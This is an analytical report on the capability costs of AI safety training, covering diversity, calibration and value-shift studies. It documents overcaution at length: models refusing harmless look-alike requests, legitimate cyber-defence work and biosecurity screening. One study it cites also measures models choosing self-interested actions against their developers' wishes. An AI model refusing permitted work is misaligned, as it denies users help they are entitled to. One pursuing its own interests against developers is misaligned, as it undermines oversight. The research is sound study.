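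The first method's results depend on the type of training. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a higher score is better on every test. StrongReject and WildChat test safety, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Safety training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
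| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| The same, with projection | 87.4 | 57.6 | 63.0 | 3.6 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 41.4 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
| The same, with projection | 72.6 | 49.4 | 63.4 | 3.4 |

With supervised fine-tuning, projection recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions, but the model became less safe on both of these tests, so some of the recovery may reflect weaker safety training. The DPO comparison avoids this problem because projection raised the scores on all four of the paper's safety tests, while the capability scores improved or fell by less than a point. Ordinary DPO had therefore reduced capability more than safety required, although its total loss was small.

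The paper's headline figure is harder to interpret because it averages the relative changes on ten tests, four of which measure safety. For supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, projection raised this "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74%. SimpleQA alone accounts for 7.5 of the 8.76 points of improvement. Projection raised the SimpleQA score from 0.53% to 3.03%, and those 2.5 points count as a 75% gain because the model had started at only 3.33%. The paper advises readers to look at the individual tests.

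The same experiment tested the older remedies on the fine-tuned Qwen model. Averaging its weights with those of the original raised its IFEval score to 61.7 but lowered its StrongReject score to 66.7, so it undid part of the safety training along with part of the damage. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data lowered IFEval to 53.4 and StrongReject to 70.4. It also more than doubled the training time, while projection added 61%. In Leike's terms, projection reduces the performance tax but adds a development tax.

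SAVeR² combines projection with reinforcement learning. Its safety rewards depend on whether the model's reasoning assesses the request, the whole response is free of harmful content, the reasoning and answer agree, and any refusal offers something useful. Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, although another language model, GPT-4o, assigns them. The same training also includes maths, coding and other general tasks.

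For DeepSeek models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, average capability stayed within 1.5 points of its starting value. In the 7-billion model, average safety rose from 44.0 to 92.8. STAR-1 reached 82.8 and lowered capability more. The two models again differed in safety, but here the safer one was also more capable, so weaker safety can't explain its higher capability.

However, the practice in maths and coding could hide a loss. When Sun and colleagues left out the general reasoning data, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score fell from 93.1 to 90.6. Leaving out only the projection gave the same lower score, so both parts seem to contribute. The average also doesn't show a fall from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. In theory, projection protects only the skills measured during training, and curvature can still erode those over many steps.

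The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Its rate of false refusals rose from 4.67% to 22.33%, even though its training included harmless prompts to prevent this. Without those prompts, the rate would have been 47.67%. A study that measured only maths, coding and knowledge would have found almost no loss in performance.

### Alignment before fine-tuning

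Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data, whereas the remedies described so far repair a finished model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data. In these documents, which included news articles, lectures and science fiction, AI systems face a high-stakes decision and behave well.

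To measure alignment, the researchers described a situation and offered two actions, one of which served the AI's own interests against its developers' wishes. The ordinary model chose this misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models received the same fine-tuning and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%.

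Tice and colleagues report that average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. The comparison did not hold safety equal, because the model under test had the larger reduction in misaligned choices. A fairer comparison would measure how much capability an ordinary model loses when fine-tuning alone reduces its misaligned choices to 9%. The result also can't show that this method achieves the same safety as those above with less loss of capability, because choosing between two described actions is a different behaviour from refusing a dangerous request.

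Adding the documents only during the last 10% of the base model's training produced most of the benefit, so the experiment doesn't require retraining from the beginning. That would take about 20,000 hours on a high-end GPU, even for a model this small. To find out why capability fell, one could train another model on the same number of synthetic documents about badly behaved AIs. If it lost just as much capability, the cause would be the use of synthetic text rather than the behaviour the documents describe.

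### Preferences across six languages

Maths tests rarely include the kinds of requests that safety training targets. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) looked for losses on harmless requests that seem dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. They compared four open models with versions whose refusals had been disabled. The test set had 1,800 prompts, 300 each in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

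For each prompt, GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers was more helpful. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. The researchers define the cost of safety as the win rate of the version with refusals disabled. A win rate of 50% means the two versions are equally helpful on balance. The table gives averages over three sets of prompts. The last column includes only pairs of answers with similar lengths, because a judge may favour longer answers.

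| Model | English (%) | Five other languages (%) | Difference (points) | Difference at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety constraints consistently reduce performance more for users of other languages than for English speakers. Their figures support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen3 or Llama. For Qwen3, English speakers lose more, which the researchers attribute to safety training that fails to take effect in other languages. The result for Llama may reflect a weak comparison, because two versions of a model that behave alike will score close to 50% however much safety constraints reduce performance. In English, the Llama version with refusals disabled still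 gave unsafe answers to only 30% of harmful prompts, compared with 84% for Gemma's.

"Cost" is also a misleading name for win rates this low. On average, the judge preferred the safety-trained Gemma in every language, so these users seem to benefit from its training, English speakers most of all. But disabling refusals may have damaged the comparison model. On ordinary tests, the altered Gemma scored 2.5 points lower in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in the other five languages. That damage would reduce the altered model's win rates and understate the capability lost to safety training. The effect would be slightly larger outside English, so it can't explain why the altered model's win rates were higher there.

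The researchers also repeated the comparison on 300 everyday requests unrelated to safety. Gemma's language gap shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's disappeared. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from requests that resemble harmful ones.

Refusals explain only part of the loss. On one of the three sets, Gemma refused fewer prompts in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), yet the version with refusals disabled won more often in Korean (38.2%) than in English (21.0%). For prompts that both versions answered, a second model, GPT-4.1, labelled the reasons for the judge's choices. The most common were that the preferred answer gave more usable detail or covered more of the question. A user who saw only the weaker answer would have no way to notice this loss.

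To check the method, Yoon and colleagues trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They mixed 20,000 more ordinary examples into one model's training data and 20,000 English safety examples into the other's. The model without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. They left out Korean because these small models wrote it badly.

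The same pattern, with the greater performance loss in English, had appeared in the larger Qwen3 model, which suggests that disabling refusals did not create it. But Qwen3 is the family in which the loss is greater for English speakers, so the replication provides little evidence about the opposite finding for Gemma and Qwen2.5. Even this careful design replaced ordinary examples with safety examples. The safety-trained version won most comparisons outside English, perhaps because the safety data contained better-written answers than the data they replaced.

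The judge's choices agreed reasonably well with people's. Three native speakers, one each of English, Korean and Chinese, judged 292 pairs without seeing its verdicts. Their verdicts matched the judge's about 77% of the time, including ties. When the person and the judge both picked a winner, they agreed in 88% to 93% of cases. Each language had only one human rater, so the check didn't measure how often two people would disagree. It also left out Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese.

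### Frontier models

The most capable commercial models are closed, so outsiders can't retrain them or switch off their refusals. Yoon and colleagues add that developers don't release versions trained only to be helpful, and that even those versions may have absorbed some safety training. The best evidence about a frontier model would come from its developer, who could train a second copy without the safety data, though this could be very expensive for a large model.

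The experiments on open models also use a simpler procedure than developers do. Huang and colleagues added safety training as a short final stage that included no maths or science. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. If mixing the data protects other skills, as the SAVeR² results suggest, a model trained this way from the start may lose much less capability than s1.1-32B did. A developer could also adjust the mix until its chosen tests showed no loss, while skills it never tested got worse.

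The largest model in these studies is DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open model released in January 2025. After SAVeR² training, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.63% to 85.29%. Sun and colleagues give no other capability score for it in their main comparison, which therefore doesn't show how the training affected its maths, coding or performance on longer tasks. Lost ability is also harder to detect in newer models, because a model that already solves nearly every problem in a test can get worse at harder work without any change in its score.

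## Experiments that measure changed outputs

A model can keep its maths and science scores while its answers become less varied, its confidence less reliable or its picture of human behaviour less accurate. Researchers detect such changes by comparing a pretrained "base" model with the finished "aligned" one. Most of these comparisons treat all the training in between, called post-training, as a single step, so they don't separate the effect of safety data from that of instruction tuning and general preference training.

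### Where in a response the change lies

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared aligned and base models one token at a time. The aligned model wrote a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same question and the response so far, and checked where it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen.

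The base model Llama-2-7b ranked its chat version's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The other tokens were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "Remember", while the models usually agreed on factual content. The KL divergence between their next-token distributions was highest at the start of the response and fell as it went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment mainly teaches a style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that base and aligned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain.

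A small share of changed tokens can still produce a very different response. At the Llama rate, a 100-token response contains about eight tokens outside the base model's top three. If the base model gave each of them a probability of 5%, it would produce all eight about four times in 100 billion. The base model also predicted each token from the aligned model's earlier words. It continues like an assistant after "Thank you for asking! The", but it might never have begun that way by itself.

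Comparing ranks also misses changes in confidence. If a token ranks first both times, it counts as unchanged even if its probability rises from 40% to 99%, which removes nearly all of the model's variety at that position.

The pattern also appears without safety training by RLHF. Lin and colleagues found similarly few shifted tokens, with many of the same words among them, in two models that had received only supervised fine-tuning. In 2025, Qi and colleagues studied safety alignment specifically and found that the aligned models' divergence from the base model dropped to almost nothing after the first few tokens.

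### Why the first tokens change most

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation, separate from the geometric theory described earlier. Score the harm of a complete response from 0 to 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the model has written $t$ tokens. The harm information at position $t$ is

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\right]$$

which measures how much that token changes the expected harm. Added over all positions, it equals the total variance of harm.

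Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. Responses that begin with "Sure" are harmful in 95% of cases, and those that begin with "Sorry" in 5%. The total variance in whether a response is harmful is 0.177. The first token accounts for 0.130 of it, or 73%, and the later tokens account for the rest.

Reinforcement learning changes a token's probability only to the extent that choosing it affects the expected score. Young proves that position $t$ contributes

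$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

to the gradient of expected harm, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the point after which nothing affects harm the "harm horizon". Positions beyond it receive no training signal from the harm score.

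The exponential tilt from earlier sections leads to the same conclusion without gradients. To apply the tilt token by token, a system multiplies each token's probability by the average of $e^{-\lambda \cdot \text{harm}}$ over the base model's possible continuations after that token, then rescales. Beyond the harm horizon, this factor is the same for every token, so rescaling cancels it and leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. The best policy under this objective therefore changes probabilities only where the choice of token can still affect harm, however strong the penalty is.

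Real networks may not follow this pattern exactly. Young also shows that, for a small penalty, the divergence at each position is at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$, but the proof in effect gives each position its own parameters. A real model uses the same weights throughout a response, so training its first token can change later ones too. The theory also doesn't explain the results for supervised fine-tuning, which corrects the model at every token. A simpler explanation may be enough for those results: the base model can already continue the text once the first few words have established what kind of text it is.

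Concentrating the change in a few tokens may also limit the loss in performance. Young notes that training a model to steer back towards safety at every position would require more total divergence and might reduce fluency or knowledge.

### Fewer different answers

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF significantly reduced the variety of a model's outputs. Researchers have since looked for the cause in the training objective. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by GX-Chen and colleagues as showing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can only target a distribution with a single peak. This claim is too general, because it doesn't hold for responses with equal rewards.

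In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured the loss by asking a model each question ten times and grouping answers with similar wording into clusters. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, the ten answers formed an average of 9.26 clusters for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 3.58 for the aligned version. All ten answers fell into one cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base version and 28.5% with the aligned version.

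Much of this difference depends on the 40-token limit on answers. In a test of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens cut the aligned model's single-cluster rate from 32% to 8% and increased the average number of clusters from 3.02 to 8.30. The opening sentences of an assistant's answers may be much more alike than the full answers, which would fit with change being concentrated in early tokens. Liu acknowledges that the wording measure also depends on length.

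The measured rate depends just as much on how answers are grouped. On the same 200 questions, three models that tested whether answers implied one another put the aligned model's single-cluster rate at only 6% to 9%. On the full set of 790 questions, the rate was 40% by wording and 79% by a numerical measure of meaning. Liu checked that numerical measure on another model by repeating it with a second, independent system. Both systems gave high rates, which Liu treats as independent confirmation. But their cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.033, so they barely agreed on which questions had lost variety.

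To find out which stage of training was responsible, Liu tested two series of models whose intermediate versions are public. The table gives the average number of clusters and, in brackets, how many of the 200 questions had only one cluster.

| Series | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral to Zephyr | 9.28 (0) | 8.63 (3) | 8.01 (8) |
| Llama to Tulu 3 | 9.46 (0) | 9.02 (0) | 9.31 (1) |

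Liu attributes the loss of variety to DPO rather than supervised fine-tuning. But in the first series the two stages removed almost the same number of clusters, and Liu's argument depends on five additional single-cluster questions. In the second series, fine-tuning reduced variety, and the final stage, which combined DPO with another form of reinforcement learning, restored most of it. The average uncertainty about the next token does support Liu's view of the first series, falling from 1.175 to 1.055 nats during fine-tuning and then to 0.776 during DPO.

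The size of the effect in other models is less certain. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave answers that formed a single cluster on only 1.0% of the 200 questions, but on 63.3% in a separate check of 30 questions. These figures are hard to reconcile, because Liu required answers to be more alike before grouping them in the check, which can only lower the rate for a given set of answers. When the model was compressed less, the rate in the check was 26.7%, which suggests that compressing models to fit on a small computer can affect the result.

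None of these experiments isolates the effect of safety data. Zephyr's preference training used a general dataset, and the open models that Liu tested rarely refuse TruthfulQA questions, so refusals probably don't explain why the models' answers are similar.

Giving the same answer ten times may be no loss when the question is factual. For example, one aligned model answered all ten times that watermelon seeds pass through harmlessly if you eat them. But some systems detect errors by sampling several answers and treating disagreement as uncertainty. If all ten agree, this method can't distinguish a correct answer from a confident mistake. On such questions, the model's uncertainty about individual tokens was still slightly informative. It was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

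A novelist who wants many different plots may be able to recover some of the lost variety. According to Liu, a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling restored 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining, so training hadn't erased all the alternatives.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To measure the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in all its answers and gets 60% of them right, the error is 0.30.

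OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a loss of calibration after post-training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found the same loss in all seven pairs of base and aligned open models they tested on MMLU-Pro. The base models' calibration errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.07, and the aligned models' from 0.33 to 0.66. Accuracy changed much less, rising in some pairs and falling in others. The aligned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 39.8% of questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.53, so its average confidence was about 93% if it was overconfident throughout.

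Hu and colleagues reduced the error by interpolating between the weights of the base and aligned models. Their mixing coefficient is 0 for the base model and 1 for the aligned one. These are results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, with accuracy and the other test scores in percent:

| Coefficient | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Calibration error | IFEval | Hard maths | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
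| 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (aligned) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

At a coefficient of 0.4, the merged model beat both parents on MMLU-Pro and reversed about 60% of the increase in calibration error. Every tested coefficient from 0.1 to 0.7 beat both parents, so the improvement did not depend on choosing 0.4. A Llama model showed a similar effect on GPQA, where a merge scored 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the aligned one. The merge's calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model.

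The Gemma merge with the best MMLU-Pro score lost nearly half of the aligned model's instruction-following score and almost a third of its maths score. A coefficient of 0.9 kept almost all of both scores but removed only a fifth of the added calibration error. The merged models therefore improve on the aligned model in accuracy and calibration on some knowledge tests, but not on every task.

The drop is even sharper on ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer. At 0.9, the model had already lost about two thirds of the aligned version's gain over the base model. Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the base model, which is already public, but the Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. Differences this small may be noise.

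It is also unclear what the ToxiGen scores measure. Hu and colleagues describe them as a measure of toxic text generation, but the base Gemma and its first three merges all scored exactly 43.2. Identical scores would be surprising for freely written text, but would make sense if the test asked models to classify statements as hateful or not and these four gave the same answer every time. The other safety test, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge, so if ToxiGen was used this way, neither test would show how often a merged model complies with a harmful request.

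These comparisons also can't identify what caused the overconfidence, because Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean all post-training. Training that rewards a single correct answer could plausibly increase confidence without any safety data.

Poor calibration matters most when another system or a person relies on the probabilities, for example to decide which answers a doctor should check. Someone who reads only the chosen answer might never notice it. Developers can often correct the average level of confidence afterwards. Liu reduced the calibration error of an uncertainty measure from 0.182 to 0.021 with a standard rescaling method fitted to questions with known answers. But rescaling doesn't help separate good answers from bad ones. If a model is 90% confident in every answer and right 40% of the time, lowering its confidence to 40% makes it perfectly calibrated without showing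 which answers to check.

### Predicting what people do

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate people in surveys and economic experiments. A model trained to give answers people approve of may be worse at predicting how people behave. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs of base and aligned models and 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games. The players divided money, bought products from a seller who might be lying, negotiated prices, or played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

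At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game, and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They calculated the correlation between these probabilities and the players' decisions, and tallied which model in each pair had the higher correlation. They also tested games played only once and choices between lotteries.

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
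|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, all rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, all rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Persuasion, first round only | 23 | 30 |
| Price negotiation, first round only | 33 | 39 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games. Prompt format explains some of this advantage but not most of it. The ratio of wins to losses was 9.7 to 1 when each model received its usual format, and still 5 to 1 when both received the same plain text. The advantage was largest in price negotiation, where the base model's correlation was typically higher by 0.35 to 0.43, depending on model size. In the repeated matrix games, the difference was 0.04 to 0.11.

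The count of wins makes the result look more certain than it is, because many of the models are closely related and all of them predicted the same decisions. The researchers also excluded comparisons in which either model gave too little probability to the valid choices, or both predicted poorly. The base models kept their advantage when the researchers changed the thresholds for these exclusions.

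Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "normative bias", in which alignment moves models' predictions towards what people should do. In one-shot games, the predictions of standard game theory had a correlation of 0.62 with human choices, and average correlations of 0.41 with the aligned models' predictions and 0.28 with the base models'. In repeated games, people retaliate, bluff and respond to how the other player has treated them, so a bias towards textbook play could make predictions worse.

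Another possible explanation is that base models are better at detecting patterns in a player's history, such as three rejected offers in a row that make another rejection likely. Their advantage appears only when there is a history, and they are trained to continue whatever pattern a text contains. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the use of history or something else is responsible. One test would be to shuffle the earlier rounds or replace them with another player's. If base models rely mainly on an individual's record, most of their advantage should disappear.

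In these games, the change hurts researchers who want to simulate long negotiations but helps those who study single decisions. It matters little to someone who wants negotiating advice. Results for surveys and other simulations are also mixed. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues in which aligned models were much worse than base models at predicting opinions. But on SimBench, which tests predictions of how groups of people respond to questions and dilemmas, Hu and colleagues report a score of 7.7 for a base model, 18.2 for its aligned version and 20.4 for the best merge.

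Shapira and colleagues only compared base models with finished ones, so the fall in predictive accuracy could come from instruction tuning, general preferences for fair and cooperative answers, or safety training. Safety data might teach a model to avoid predicting deception, for example, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

### When changing one value changes others

Training a model to give more weight to security might also make it more conformist or less open to new experiences. Chen and Shen (2026) measure such side effects in *Value Alignment Tax*, using ten broad values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, power, hedonism and tradition. Their dataset pairs social situations from several countries with actions that express or violate a value. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention, and the researchers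 calculate how much its support for each value has changed.

They use two kinds of measure. The first divides the average change in another value by the change in the target value. If support for security rises by 0.1 and support for stimulation falls by 0.3, the result is −3. The second, the "value alignment tax" itself, asks whether values move together from one situation to another. It starts from a table $R$ of the correlations between the changes in each pair of values. The overall tax is

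$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\|R\|_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\|R\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared correlations.

The tax can miss a large side effect. If support for stimulation fell by exactly 0.3 in every situation, the change would not vary with anything else, so it would add nothing to the tax. The tax also counts helpful and harmful changes alike, as Chen and Shen make clear. In this report's terms, it measures one aspect of distortion rather than a cost.

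The published numbers also don't fit the formula. Every value has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the formula can't give a result below 1, but Chen and Shen report results between 0.09 and 0.15 for steering by prompts. They may have left out the self-correlations, in which case the typical correlation between two different values is a third of the reported figure, or 0.03 to 0.05, which is very weak.

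The tax also hardly depended on whether an intervention worked. Chen and Shen steered four models by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. The largest gain on a target value was 0.83, for Gemini on hedonism, and the worst result was −0.18, for GPT-4o-mini on stimulation. The tax was 0.13 in both cases. It varied somewhat by model, from 0.09–0.12 for Qwen to 0.12–0.15 for GPT-4o-mini. Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with substantially different taxes, but these figures could also mean that some models' ratings shift together whenever the prompt changes. Adding irrelevant examples to the prompt would show how much of the tax appears without any attempt to change a value.

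They also trained a small Qwen model to reduce its support for power, and measured it at six points during training. With DPO, the gain reached 0.125, and the tax ranged from 0.122 to 0.158. With supervised fine-tuning, the tax was lower, at 0.099 to 0.128, but the gain never exceeded 0.029 and was slightly negative at the end. The paper's text nevertheless describes supervised fine-tuning as achieving the higher gain. Because supervised fine-tuning barely changed the model's support for power, its lower tax doesn't show how much a larger change would disturb other values.

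One advantage of this design over comparisons of base and finished models is that the researchers know which value each intervention targeted. But supporting security or opposing power differs from refusing dangerous requests, so the results provide little evidence about the side effects of safety data.

### Isolating the effect of safety data

An experiment could isolate the effect of safety data by changing only that part of the post-training mixture. Yoon and colleagues came close when they trained two Qwen3-8B models for their language comparison, one with safety examples and one with ordinary examples in their place. The same approach would work for the properties described here. Researchers could ask both models the same harmless questions ten times, compare their calibration, and test how well they predict human decisions.

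The preference stage would need a similar pair of models, one trained on comparisons that include harmfulness and the other on an equal number that don't. Both runs would need the same KL penalty, since the penalty also affects variety. Researchers would have to check that the safety data changed how the models handle harmful requests. Otherwise, finding no side effects might only mean that the safety training had failed.

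Results for harmless and harmful test questions should also be reported separately. A model that refuses every dangerous request in the same words will give ten identical answers to each. If such requests made up 20% of the questions and the base model's single-cluster rate was 1%, the rate could rise to about 21% without any loss of variety on harmless questions. Liu warns that refusals could inflate the measure this way for commercial models with strict filters. Separate results would show whether safety training had made the model repetitive in general or only when it refuses.

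## Costs observed in deployed systems

A company that runs a chatbot can count refusals among the requests people actually send, with every filter and standing instruction in place, whereas researchers in a controlled experiment choose the questions. But the company usually has no record of how the same system would have answered without those filters and instructions. Refusal logs also omit people who have stopped asking, and answers that are less helpful but not refusals. Such answers accounted for part of the loss in Yoon and colleagues' cross-language study.

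### Harmless questions that look dangerous

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions for *XSTest* that share words with dangerous ones, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft. They added 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. They read every response themselves and counted it as a partial refusal if it mixed refusing with answering, for example by warning against killing time and then suggesting things to do at an airport.

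| Model | Full refusals of harmless questions (%) | Partial refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2 |

A system prompt is a set of instructions the developer places before the user's message. The Llama rows compare the same weights with and without one, so Meta's prompt caused the difference between 14% and 38%. Meta dropped the prompt after early results from this test and other criticism. Mistral's model refused almost nothing, but complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested.

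Röttger and colleagues attribute refusals of safe questions to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions about violent acts in a safe setting such as a game, often after correctly identifying the setting.

These questions soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all of them. Cui and colleagues therefore automated the writing of new prompts. A lightly restricted model produced harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless requests on a similar subject. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. This gave 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues selected about 1,000 of these that several leading models refused, and kept 600 toxic prompts for comparison.

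Among 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also refused more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean an identical ordering). The models came from different developers and differed in size and training, so the correlation doesn't show how many more harmless prompts a given model would refuse if it were made safer. The correlation could arise because some developers make their models readier to refuse, regardless of how well the models distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones. Newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, though later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less safe.

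The hard subset probably contains some prompts that deserve refusal. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were still harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful. That is about 1,400 of the 80,000, more than the number in the hard subset. The actual share is lower, but choosing prompts that models refuse would tend to select the harmful ones that remain.

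### Refusal rates in newer models

Refusal rates are much lower in tests on more ordinary requests. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's published results from late 2025, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of benign requests, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%.

The newest of the three had the highest rate, and its refusals clustered around chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Cui and colleagues measured a rate of 73% for the older Claude 2.1, but they designed their prompts to provoke refusals, so their figure is not comparable with these rates.

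In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic places the model's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic found, however, that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate cybersecurity requests than Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, though it also refused malicious ones much more reliably.

Rates can be low on average but very high in a specialist field. *BioFirewall* (2026) gives counts for a biosecurity task in which models had to screen 200 sequences, half stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

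| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused (of 100) | Harmless stand-ins refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 |

The task was meant to catch dangerous sequences, so a model that refused a toxin stand-in also failed at it. A laboratory relying on Sonnet 5 would have had no verdict on 47% of the set. The counts don't show whether the refusals came from the models' training or from a separate filter.

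### Students defending a network

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of refusals in real work. It analyses 2,390 legitimate conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. All three models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models.

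*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) reports an overall refusal rate of 12.2% for requests for help with cyber defence. The paper calls this "outright refusal", but the figure also includes deflections and vague advice. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack, and 34.3% for malware analysis. No requests to analyse logs were refused.

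Prompts containing any of eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused at 2.72 times the rate of prompts without them. Students who said they were authorised, or that they were defending a network in a competition, were also refused more often. The overall refusal rate is a weighted average of the rates with and without each feature, so these rates can be used to estimate how many prompts had that feature.

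| Prompts | Refused (%) | Number of prompts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| With a security-sensitive word | 30.5 | 120 |
| Without one | 11.2 | 2,270 |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8 | 135 |
| Without one | 11.6 | 2,255 |
| With both | 50.0 | 10 |

Nearly nine in ten refusals were therefore responses to prompts with none of the listed words. The 50% rate, which Campbell and colleagues call the highest in the dataset, is based on only about ten prompts.

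Their own analysis also suggests that the models reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to harmful requests rather than simply matching keywords. They trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, and it ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one about 83% of the time. When the program was given only the sensitive words and statements of authorisation, that figure fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

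The researchers removed the statements of authorisation and sent the prompts again. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about 11 prompts. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. Chatbots can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a firmer test would resend the original prompts too and count how many refusals disappeared by chance.

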